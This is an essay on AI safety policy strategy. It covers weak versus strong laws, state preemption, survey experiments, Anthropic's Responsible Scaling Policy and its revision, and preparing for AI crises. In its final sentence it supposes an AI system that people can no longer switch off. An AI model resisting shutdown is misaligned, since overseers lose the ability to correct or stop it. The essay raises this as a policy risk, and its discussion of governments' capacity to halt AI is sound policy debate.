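A weak US law on cigarette warnings delayed stronger rules on advertising, but only for a fixed period. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission planned to require packs and advertisements to state that smoking may cause death from cancer. The next year Congress instead required a milder label on packs. It barred states from requiring any other health warning on packs, and barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. Congress later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio,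 starting in 1971.

The record on AI is short and mixed. California's SB 53 became the model for a weaker version of New York's RAISE Act, so a modest law in one state helped to limit the law in another. But even with SB 53 in place, a California senator has proposed a cap on research compute.

Overriding state laws would do more damage than passing weak laws. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill. Only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock conclude that a broad override would be hard to reverse and that Congress would be unlikely to pass much AI regulation soon afterwards. They would let Congress replace state rules one at a time, for example with a bill that overrides state transparency laws and creates a federal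 one. A legislator offered a modest federal law should therefore first check what it would stop states from doing.

Six experiments published in 2019 tested whether a weak policy draws support away from a strong one. In the first, 70 percent of participants backed a carbon tax of $40 a ton when it was the only policy on offer. Only 55 percent backed it in another group, who could also choose a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable energy by default, and who were free to choose both. Offering a nudge about retirement saving instead did not reduce support for the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

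The order of the questions also affected experts. Among alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76 percent backed the tax when the researchers asked about it first, compared with 59 percent when they asked about the nudge first.

A 15-point fall in survey support doesn't mean that a law is 15 points less likely to pass. Participants made hypothetical choices in one sitting, so the experiments can't show what happens after a weak policy has visibly fallen short for several years. In a larger repeat of the first experiment, the falls were only about 8 points and not statistically significant, though the combined results of all the climate experiments were clear.

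Participants in the last experiment tended to wrongly rate the nudge at least as effective as the tax. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax was 72 percent rather than 60, and support for the nudge hardly changed. To maintain support for a stronger measure, a legislator can say how much of the risk a modest bill would leave in place. Asking for the strong measure first should also help, since in the experiments this didn't reduce support for the weak one.

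### The case for taking what can pass

Holden Karnofsky wants a global pause but also supports much weaker measures. In 2023 he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop building more capable general AI, making more of the most advanced chips and looking for better algorithms. Work would resume only when people knew how to continue with negligible risk. But he wasn't sure he should campaign for a global pause, because that might produce only a partial one.

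He thought a broadly popular US law that capped training runs at their current size would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined. It would show the world that the US took the danger seriously. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgment. Both measures are partial, but the first could build support for stronger ones, while the second could make people think the warnings had been false.

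Karnofsky preferred conditional commitments, in which companies agree to stop if their models become dangerous before safeguards are ready. People who think the danger is remote can accept such a promise because they don't expect to have to keep it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls hoping that governments would treat the companies' promises as a minimum if political will became strong, while the promises might be the best anyone could get if it stayed weak. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a financial interest in how strictly governments regulate the company.

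Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists, people who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, not to campaign for more than a standard cost-benefit analysis supports. A policy that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming harm could justify cutting Social Security to pay for sealed underground colonies. No democratic government could adopt and keep such a policy.

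They also think the extra safety would be small, because the best projects already pass the cost-benefit test and later ones overlap with them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research that halves the chance of spread removes half a percentage point. Early detection that halves the chance of catastrophe after spread would remove half a point on its own, but only a quarter of a point once the research is safer.

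Shulman and Thornley would keep to this limit in private as well as in public, because other citizens may shut campaigners out if they suspect them of planning to impose heavy burdens once in power. Campaigners can still try to change what people want. If Americans became willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could justifiably spend $1.65 billion a year on it.

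Someone who believes the risk of extinction is high enough can follow Shulman and Thornley's rule and still campaign for a halt. At $7 million a life, cutting that risk by 15 percentage points would be worth about $345 trillion to Americans alive today, or more than 11 years of US GDP. Prices based on small risks may not apply to one this large, but even a tenth of that sum would justify a very costly halt. Campaigners would have to persuade voters that the risk is this large, but wouldn't need to change their views on the value of future generations.

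### The case for asking only for a halt

People who think only a halt can work put the modest measure's *m* close to zero, and they count any reduction it causes in the chance of a halt as a loss. They also make two other arguments.

One argument for holding out is that modest measures can divert effort from stronger ones. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had wanted campaigners to push for direct limits on training compute, but estimated that about 60 percent of the AI safety field's talent and money went instead to testing models and designing conditional commitments. Another participant thought this overstated the shift. If the estimate is even half right, though, modest measures crowded out stronger ones by occupying people who might have campaigned for them.

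The other argument is that modest requests mislead the public. Voters judge a danger partly by the remedy experts propose, so an expert who fears extinction but asks only for paperwork sounds less worried than they are. Karnofsky has tried to avoid this by saying openly that company policies are not enough. When Robert Wiblin asked him in an interview how rationally the world was responding to advanced AI, he rated humanity's handling of AI "pretty close to a 0" out of 10. But readers can easily miss such statements. One commenter complained that Karnofsky's line about not leaving AI safety to the companies was a single sentence, two-thirds of the way through a long post.

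Karnofsky replied in the same discussion that political will had fallen short even for conditional rules, and that he saw almost none for immediate limits. He thought this counted more against the pause campaign than against his own approach. But campaigners put much less effort into the pause than into conditional rules, so the comparison isn't a fair test.

People in this dispute often treat two decisions as one, and the inequality helps to separate them. A legislator deciding how to vote should usually accept a modest bill, because a halt is currently so unlikely that passing the bill can't reduce its chances by much. Campaigners deciding how to spend the next year have a better reason to ask for more, because working for a reporting duty takes time they could use to make a halt more likely.

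### Can calling a policy infeasible make it so?

The halt's 2 percent chance is the product of a 20 percent chance that a president pushes hard for it and a 10 percent chance that the push succeeds. If advisers read 2 percent as "infeasible" and drop the idea, the chance of a push might fall to 10 percent. The overall chance would then be 1 percent, which would make the advisers' pessimism look justified.

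AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists reasons people give for not trying to slow AI down. One is that convincing AI professors of the danger is practically impossible, let alone convincing the huge number of people whose agreement a slowdown would need. In September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies backed coordinated checkpoints on AI capabilities. Checkpoints are far from a slowdown, but people who accepted this argument would not have expected that support.

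Companies can add to the pessimism as well as suffer from it. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that Anthropic treats political will as outside its control, although its chief executive's public statements help to create or destroy it. Carlsmith sees the same danger between countries, because announcing that a rival will never cooperate makes cooperation less likely.

Experts can limit the damage by estimating separately how likely anyone is to try and how likely they are to succeed if they do. Inflating either estimate would also be a mistake, because a legislator who believes it may spend a whole session on a bill that was never going to pass.

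### Keeping stronger options open

Some measures do little to reduce the risk now but make a stronger response possible later. Their benefit is mostly option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Winter and Bullock build a whole strategy on this idea. They would have governments avoid strict rules for now and prepare to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Their proposals include:

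- **Reporting to a federal agency.** Under a proposed rule that the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent an email every few months.
- **Protection for whistleblowers.** SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to manage catastrophic risks. A bipartisan Senate bill would protect others who report serious dangers, even when no one has broken a law.
- **Definitions that an agency can update.** SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of its passage by the legislature, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.
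- **Expert staff.** A reserve of specialists from industry could advise the government in an emergency.

Winter and Bullock think strict rules are a bad idea today, but they ask people who disagree to support these measures anyway, and many could. Carlsmith wants governments to "build the brakes" so that they can slow AI down if stronger evidence shows they must. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, would start with an off switch. All of these proposals need officials who know what the companies are doing and have the means to act on it.

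Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its critics. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appear to have used powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish an American company. Yet an agency with excellent information and no authority to stop a training run hasn't really kept open the option of stopping one. A compromise would be to write that power into law now, limit it to narrowly defined circumstances, and require a court to review its use.

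They also say governments should devote an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to such preparation. Given the stakes, that is easier to defend for money than for political capital. A committee that works on hiring rules all spring has less time for audits, so preparation competes with other measures for legislators' attention.

### Commitments triggered by evidence

A rule that takes effect only when a model becomes dangerous should be easier to pass than one that applies today. Anthropic tried a voluntary version in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards once a model passed certain capability levels, and a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

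In some ways the policy succeeded as a step toward stronger measures. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such plans. The policy also led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky, who led the change, saw no plausible way to protect the company's models from state-backed hackers within about two years without something like a pause, possibly lasting years.

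The triggers were also much less clear than Anthropic had expected. In May 2025 it adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low, but more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. By the time a long laboratory study ended, more powerful models were already available. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also acknowledged having a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force a very burdensome response.

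In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi treats the reversal as a question of trust. Commenters on Karnofsky's post objected that a promise the company can rewrite at any time isn't a commitment, and that some people had based career decisions on it. Karnofsky replied that he had never expected one company to pause while others raced, and that early descriptions of such policies allowed for exceptions.

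A law could fix some of this, because the company couldn't repeal it, its competitors would have to obey it too, and an outside body could decide when a model had crossed the threshold. The law would still have to specify what happens while the evidence is unclear. Developers would have to stop during those nine months if they must prove that the risk is low, but could carry on if the government must prove that it is high. The first rule is far stronger and would be far harder to pass, so legislators who agree on a "trigger" may still disagree about who must prove the risk.

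A precise trigger for action may be better than a scientifically ideal one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate disaster. When they didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes. Passing a fixed compute threshold or failing a test is a crude sign of danger, but everyone can see when a developer has done so. However, a false alarm would make the next alarm less credible.

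### Preparing for a crisis

Political interest in AI safety can disappear quickly. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but when the same series of meetings reached Paris in early 2025, the US vice president said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, advises campaigners to have detailed plans ready for when interest returns, perhaps after an accident. Meanwhile, they can help governments prepare for emergencies such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids, which officials want to do regardless of their views on extinction risk.

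Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of crisis plans. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in a set of scenarios, what would trigger action and what resources they would use. The registry's staff would look for gaps, such as two plans that each rely on the other party to shut a system down. Companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Companies would have reasons to resist even if the authority shared the plans only with the organisations involved, because fixed triggers limit their freedom to decide later and most of the benefit goes to others.

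Much of this is cheap. A draft law costs some staff time, and the $100 million a year proposed for CAISI would pay for a good deal of testing and expertise. Verification equipment for a treaty costs more; Rodriguez and Cox estimate single-digit billions of dollars. Time is scarcer than money, because agencies need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing.

An invented example shows what a government loses by starting to prepare late. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of a crisis that makes strong action possible, only the first crisis counts, and after five years it is too late. Preparation takes two years. A prepared government would have a 40 percent chance of using the crisis to adopt a measure that cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, while an unprepared one would have a 10 percent chance. Being ready when the crisis comes would therefore cut the risk by an extra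 6 points on average.

| Preparation starts | Ready for a crisis in | Chance that the first crisis comes then | Extra cut in risk, compared with never preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Years 3 to 5 | 22% | 1.3 pp |
| In two years | Year 5 | 7% | 0.4 pp |

The two-year delay loses about 70 percent of the benefit. Waiting for the crisis before starting loses all of it.

Some options can also be lost before any crisis. A developer can withhold a dangerous model only while nobody else has a copy, so one theft could permanently remove that option. Limits on chips become less effective as algorithms improve. The first unmistakable sign of danger could be an AI system that people can no longer switch off, and then even a finished plan would be of little use.
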